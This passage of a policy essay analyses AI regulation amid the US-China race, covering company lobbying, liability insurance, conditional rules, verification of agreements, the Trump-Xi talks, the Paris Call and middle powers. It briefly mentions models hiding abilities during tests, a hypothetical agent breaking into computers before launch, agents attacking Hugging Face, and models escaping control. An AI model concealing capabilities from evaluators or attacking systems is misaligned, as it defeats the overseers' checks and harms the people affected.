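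The 2025 submissions give little support to the claim that AI companies seek regulation to keep newcomers out. OpenAI and Google asked for fewer obligations, not the costly licences that would more naturally serve that aim. Anthropic favoured compulsory testing, but it had done so since at least March 2025, before it led the industry, so it didn't adopt that position to protect its lead.

Anthropic might gain from the rules it wants. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on how fast models improve would tend to preserve the ranking at the time the limit took effect. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging". One reason is that rivals who agree to hold back their products may be running a cartel under competition law. Karpf agrees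 that the race is dangerous, but he doesn't want the industry to police itself. Whether the rules would shut out newcomers depends on details such as size thresholds. If expensive audits applied to every start-up, Sacks would have a strong case.

Critics also suspect that AI companies' warnings are a sales pitch. Bloomberg reports that Anthropic suggested in June that the world might benefit from a slowdown, days after filing confidentially to go public. Some call such warnings "doom marketing" because they also advertise how powerful the company's product is. But telling investors that sales may have to grow more slowly would be unlikely to raise the share price.

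The submissions support Sacks more strongly on liability. OpenAI had asked for protection from it, and Google didn't want to pay for its customers' misuse. None of Amodei's three steps would give companies immunity, though an agreed safety standard could help them argue in court that they had taken reasonable care.

However, fear of lawsuits doesn't make the danger any less real. A company faces enormous damages only if its model could plausibly cause enormous harm, and liability is meant to make managers careful to prevent such harm. Sacks's advice also depends on victims being able to sue. If Congress overrode state law so broadly that they no longer could, companies would have less reason to be responsible on their own.

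No law stops a company from slowing down alone. According to the race models, it may not want to because a rival could overtake it and release something just as dangerous. Sacks had reportedly made a similar argument in May against the voluntary government review. He can consistently oppose compulsory delay and accept voluntary delay, but a company would lose as much time either way.

Trump's objection contradicts Sacks's. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and concluded that their concerns were not genuine. Sacks thought the rules would help those same leaders, but a rule could not protect Anthropic from new competitors if it also ruined the company.

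### Do promises survive competition?

Amodei's offer of evaluators was voluntary, and his company had recently withdrawn a more demanding commitment. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. It reasoned that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world might become less safe.

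This is the race argument again, except that the rival could be another American company. The argument may well be correct, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and a pledge to stop is mainly useful when others won't stop. Its customers and employees had reason to think it had considered this.

Other companies have also dropped self-imposed restrictions. AI Now reports that OpenAI removed its ban on military uses in 2024, and that Google changed its guidelines in February 2025 to allow AI for weapons and surveillance. Google had adopted its ban after employees protested in 2018. The two bans were ethical limits rather than safety tests, but nobody outside the companies could enforce them either.

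In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed it within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signatories objected that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Amodei had already conceded part of this objection in September, when he wrote that AI was starting to build its successors at Anthropic as well. The organisers also cited the February decision.

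Amodei (2026) defends Anthropic's strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also from November. He hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company adopts a safety practice and competitors copy it to attract staff and customers. Anthropic asks recruits who join because of such a practice to say so to the companies they turned down. Amodei admits that this works best if Anthropic leads, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. He says the company has several times given up revenue or part of its lead to follow its mission.

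The best evidence for his view is how quickly Altman copied the promise of evaluators. That practice was fairly easy to adopt because it didn't require OpenAI to delay a model. The pledge to pause could have meant losing a lot of time, and competition weakened it. Companies may therefore compete to offer more transparency while refusing to delay their models.

By November, Anthropic had begun working with the evaluators. Amodei also proposed that Congress require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators, and that it limit AI's self-improvement and how fast frontier AI advances. A law would solve the problem Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the pledge, at least among American companies. If a bill along these lines reaches Congress, observers can more easily judge Anthropic by whether it lobbies for the clauses that would burden it most. Amodei still rejects a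 complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

### A convenient argument can be true

OpenAI would save money and trouble if Congress overrode state laws, but that doesn't make its claim about China false. Checking the claim means measuring how long each law delays a company and comparing that delay with the American lead over China. By that test, OpenAI's argument is weak against California's light reporting duties and much stronger against a licensing process that takes a year. OpenAI's motive is a reason to check its argument carefully, and critics of the companies need to check their own just as carefully.

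It is hard to tell whether the race claim drives policy or is only used to justify it. One sign that a company is sincere would be its support for rules that protect the American lead at its own expense. Theft of model weights could erase that lead, so a company that feared China above all might want heavy penalties for developers with poor security. In 2025 Anthropic asked for security standards, shared intelligence and incentives in government contracts. OpenAI suggested security requirements for data centres abroad, but neither company proposed that it be fined if it let its weights be stolen.

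The September refusal is the best evidence about the government's motives. Trump cited China even though the heads of the leading developers wanted more oversight, so he can't just have been repeating what those companies told him. The race seems to matter to him independently, although Huang and Sacks were also pressing for the same outcome. The cancelled signing in May also suggests this, since Trump made that decision hours after Sacks reportedly warned him about China. But Sacks had also warned about licensing, which many of Trump's supporters dislike for reasons unrelated to China.

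Other decisions fit the race argument less well. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. If staying ahead of China had been his first concern, he would have been reluctant to make that deal, unless he thought keeping Chinese developers dependent on American chips was worth more. The Senate also rejected the ban on state AI laws despite the race argument.

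Internal records would be better evidence than any speech of whether the race shaped policy or was used to justify it afterward. They could show that officials estimated how many weeks a safety review would take, compared the delay with the American lead, and changed the review as a result, or that officials had already chosen light rules and only then looked for an argument about China.

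## Can a country keep both its lead and its rules?

A country can keep both its lead and its rules if the rules cause almost no delay, or if its rival has to follow them too. It can adopt the first kind of rule on its own, but rules that bind a rival require some way of knowing what the rival is doing, and the United States and China have barely begun to discuss that.

### Rules a country can adopt alone

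Disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection are the easiest rules to keep during a race. They cost frontier developers very little and don't delay launches, so a country that is seven months ahead can adopt all three without losing any of its lead.

Disclosure rules fail when nobody acts on what they reveal. In the hypothetical case, an engineer at Corvane knew before launch that the company's agent broke into computers. If she had reported this to an official, the sixty patients would have been safer only if the official understood the danger and could delay the launch. SB 53 provides for fines but not for blocking a release. Legislators could add a narrow emergency power, such as a 30-day postponement on published grounds that only a judge could extend. It would delay a release only when somebody had found a serious problem, and the company would know the grounds in advance,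 which Anthropic did not in June. Officials could still misuse the power or be too timid to use it.

Liability has a different weakness because a company cannot pay damages greater than its assets. A law could address this by requiring frontier developers to carry insurance. If an insurer thought Corvane's agent had a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage, it would charge at least $10 million a year. If three weeks of extra testing would halve that chance, Corvane would save about $5 million in premiums, so it would run the tests if the delay cost less than that. The government would not have to decide how long testing should take.

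American nuclear power companies already work in a similar way. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, each operator buys private insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all operators contribute, so each has a reason to care about the others' safety. The act also caps the industry's total payments. An AI version would probably need a cap too, because no insurer could cover the cost of a pandemic that AI helped cause.

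Insurers have long records of car crashes but almost none of accidents with frontier models. They might therefore charge too little, which would encourage recklessness, or refuse to sell policies. In 2025 several American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies. If a government made insurance compulsory and nobody would sell it, the rule would amount to a ban on frontier models.

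### Rules that tighten on a condition

A country can also promise to tighten its rules if its rival does. For example, Congress could require one month of testing now and three months once China requires three. If China doesn't copy American work, only the difference between the two countries' delays affects the lead. A seven-month American lead would shrink to six months while only the United States tested, and return to seven if both countries tested for three months.

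With those numbers, a China that cared only about catching up would refuse to match the rule, because refusing would leave it six months behind and agreeing would leave it seven. It would agree only if it also feared the danger, or if refusing hurt it in some other way.

Environmental diplomacy has both failures and successes. The EU promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 20% by 2020, and by 30% if other developed countries made comparable commitments. It never decided that they had, so the stricter target never applied. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, worked better. It took effect only after countries responsible for two-thirds of the consumption of the chemicals it controlled had joined, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

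Under an AI law of this kind, somebody would have to judge whether the rival's rule is really equivalent. China could require three months of testing and fill them with questions about politics. An American administration that disliked the stricter rule could always find that China had not met the condition.

Other conditional rules depend on what a model can do. Once a model can break into a company's network unaided, a law might require its developer to give it only to vetted defenders until outside testers have checked its safeguards. Trump's June order contains a voluntary version of this. Such a rule would not delay most models, only those for which a delay is easiest to justify.

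A rule that applies once a model's abilities cross a threshold is weak because those abilities are hard to measure. A model may hide an ability during a test, and a developer might not look hard for one that would delay its product. Legislators might also raise the threshold as soon as one of their own country's companies crossed it. Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause was a private rule of this type, and a national law could face the same pressure from foreign competitors.

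### Spending the lead

If Corvane is seven months ahead, it could spend three of those testing and repairing its model and still launch four months before its rival has anything as good. A government can try to extend the lead by slowing the rival, for example by limiting its access to advanced chips and preventing theft of model weights.

The plan fails if companies use the extra months for something else. A developer with an American competitor two weeks behind it can wait only two weeks before the competitor catches up, so the government would have to make all its leading developers wait together. No American law requires this. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's view that American companies must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. His argument supports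 having a lead, but the plan requires giving up part of it.

The main objection is that holding a rival back provokes it. Chinese officials cannot tell whether Americans are using the extra months to make AI safe or to build weapons, and losing access to chips hurts China equally either way. Losing access also gives China a stronger reason to make its own chips. Bessent said Chinese companies had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they are allowed to buy, while they tried to build a domestic supply. He thought they were probably many years behind.

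Recent events give the objection some support. The Commerce Department moved to tighten its chip restrictions on November 16, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counted the new restrictions among the threats to an already fragile détente. But Xi still met Trump, and the two governments continued to discuss AI safety, partly by keeping it separate from chip controls. An American proposal in September left out chip controls, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) found the chip dispute unresolved after the November meeting.

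Chip restrictions have not prevented undemanding forms of cooperation. Nothing has yet tested whether China would accept a more demanding form, such as slowing its own developers, while the United States was restricting China's access to chips.

### What would an agreement have to verify?

An agreement removes the disadvantage of being careful alone, but each side must have reason to believe the other is complying. How hard it is to verify compliance depends on what they agree to do.

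| Agreement | What inspectors must find out | How they could do it | How a country could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | Whether each side reports serious incidents | Compare reports with what victims, leaks and spies reveal | Hide incidents that stay inside a laboratory |
| Shared testing standards | Whether developers ran the tests and reported them honestly | Repeat the tests on released models | Test one version and release another |
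| A limit on training | How many advanced chips each side has, and what they are doing | Sales records, satellite images, electricity use and visits to data centres | Hide chips or spread them over many small sites |
| A limit on AI improving itself | What developers' internal models do all day | Place inspectors inside companies, with access to records | Describe the work as ordinary programming |
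| Human control of military AI | How weapons software would behave in a war | Inspect the software, which no military would welcome | Change the settings after inspectors leave |

Shared testing standards are the most practical of the ambitious options. Developers would have to run an agreed set of tests before release and hand over the results, which might take weeks. British and American testers have already examined Kimi K3, though they do not regulate its Chinese developer. Chinese testers would find it harder to examine the best American models because the weights are secret, so an equal exchange would require American companies to give them some access. The American and Chinese governments would also have to be careful about sharing hacking tests, since attackers can learn what to try from a good one.

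A joint slowdown would require far more of companies. They might have to limit the size of their training runs, declare where their chips are and let inspectors in. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city, and few factories can make the most advanced chips. But nobody can tell from outside whether chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Researchers have proposed chips that keep a tamper-resistant record of their computations, which inspectors could compare with a company's declarations.

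Even a perfectly enforced limit on computing power would weaken with time. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, the limit would have to fall to an eighth of its original level within two years to hold capabilities steady.

Inspectors do not need to catch every violation at once. Suppose the United States and China agree to develop AI at half the usual pace, and one secretly continues at full speed. If inspectors take six months to notice, the cheating country gains three months of progress at the usual pace. A seven-month American lead would shrink to four months if China cheated and grow to ten if the United States did. The leader can therefore tolerate slower detection than the follower, and Chinese officials might reasonably demand stricter inspections than Americans do.

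### What have Trump and Xi agreed?

Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York on September 20, 2026, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue within their regular trade talks (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026).

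Xi then made a state visit to the United States from September 23 to 25. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round by November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they would also speed up work on military crisis communications.

The two governments used different terms for the subject. According to CBS News, the White House said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". But *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, and the Chinese one still uses "AI".

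Neither Trump nor Xi promised at their summit to test or delay an AI model. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, saw "no specific new AI developments" in the summit. Trump wanted to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is" and described the Justice Department as the main guardrail. Xi called for AI to remain "under human control".

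In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the US and Chinese governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). That could be a first step towards shared standards, but *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development.

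EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reports that a week later the incident channel still had no public staffing plan or procedure for responding to an alert. These details matter because an AI incident is harder to recognise than a missile launch. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, for example, American officials might have seen an embarrassing accident at a private company, while Chinese officials would have wanted to know whether the agents could spread. A government also has reason to keep quiet if an alert would reveal what its best models can do.

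Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he gave a narrower version, that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The difference is large because a drone that picks its own target makes a military decision without launching a major operation. Neither side has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The agreement is broader than Xi's 2024 understanding with Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

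These agreements slow neither country down and require almost nothing of companies. They are still useful, because officials who have never compared testing methods are unlikely to negotiate inspections. They are also evidence against the claim that diplomacy with China is pointless. But at the Shenzhen meeting, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged coordination on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*). The two leaders plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

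### The Paris Call

Other governments have tried to make progress without the two leading countries. On November 9, 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The full text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine governments, including Britain, Canada, France and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The United States, China, Google and Meta are not on the list. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* gives a slightly different list and reports that others may still sign.

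The developers that signed promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. Unlike rules that apply only at release, the shutdown promise addresses the danger of a model escaping control before anyone sells it. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognised that laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

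The commitment to outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with their existing practices, so a company that already does little could argue that it complies. The signatories also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this adds nothing where the authorities have none.

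The Call has no deadlines, common risk limits or penalties. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it has no means of enforcement, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). The complaint is fair, because if Corvane had signed, it would have promised to disclose the break-ins its engineer found, but nobody could have punished it for staying silent.

The agreement's most useful provisions may be those on sharing evaluation results. Signatories agreed to publish their non-sensitive results in a standard format and to create a shared public collection of them. A common format would make it easier to compare companies and, later, to write a binding standard. Britain hopes to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). That would be a natural time for governments to replace the phrase "where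 appropriate" with a list of required tests.

### Can the United Nations do more?

On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework within a year for managing AI risks, including independent oversight. The Paris Call has no such deadline, but Guterres has no power to enforce his, and his term ends on December 31. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took about three years to negotiate, and nuclear technology was easier to inspect than AI.

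The UN has the advantage of including both the United States and China. But its General Assembly cannot bind them, and either can veto a Security Council resolution. A year might be enough to agree on a modest framework with common definitions of an incident and a schedule for negotiating inspections, but probably not on a joint slowdown, which Trump opposes.

Some Americans also distrust the forum because China is so active in it. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that Beijing uses AI governance diplomacy to win influence in developing countries and spread standards that suit Chinese companies. China has proposed a series of international initiatives since 2023. If other governments adopted Chinese standards, the paper argues, Chinese models would become easier to export, while American companies would face higher costs and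 political dilemmas. It also warns that Chinese safety standards protect the Communist Party. One Chinese safety benchmark tests how models handle "sensitive politics", such as territorial disputes.

The warning about political content is well founded, since Chinese regulation mostly concerns what chatbots say. The harm to American companies is a forecast. But even if Wong and Fedasiuk are right about Beijing's motives, that doesn't mean the United States should stay away. They recommend that Washington join international forums and shape the rules, because China will gain influence if it is the only great power taking part. Negotiators could also avoid much of the problem by limiting shared tests to dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, which can be tested for without referring to anyone's politics.

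### What can middle powers do?

Middle powers are advanced economies that do not lead in frontier AI, such as Japan, Canada and most of Europe. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) argues that their choices depend on how the leading countries treat AI. If the leading countries guard their best models like weapons, a middle power needs the backing of one of them, and must prove that it is useful and can prevent leaks. If they sell AI like oil, a middle power mainly needs money. In either case, it depends on chips and models that other countries control.

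The United States has already begun to gather partners, signing an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries in November. When asked about the agreement, China's foreign ministry objected to dividing AI by ideology or forming closed and exclusive circles, as 曾 reported in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026).

Some middle powers control something the leaders need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Netherlands could in theory refuse to supply a country that rejected inspections, but it has restricted sales to China under American pressure and would find it much harder to act against the United States.

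Testing is a more realistic contribution. Results from Britain's AI Security Institute could help countries that cannot afford an institute of their own. Sierra Leone, which signed the Paris Call, might learn from a British report that a model is unsafe for its hospitals. Middle powers could also supply inspectors for a future agreement, since neither the United States nor China would want the other's officials inspecting its data centres.

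Middle powers could also use their combined market. If they all required the same independent test before a frontier model went on sale, a developer could run it once and sell in all of them, which would take less time than a separate procedure in each country. They could also require proof of insurance, so that patients in Oslo could claim compensation if an American company's AI agent injured them. A developer might respond by withholding its model, as Meta did in Europe, and Washington might threaten tariffs. A group of wealthy countries could withstand that pressure more easily than one country, but each would have to accept that its own companies might get the newest models later than their competitors.
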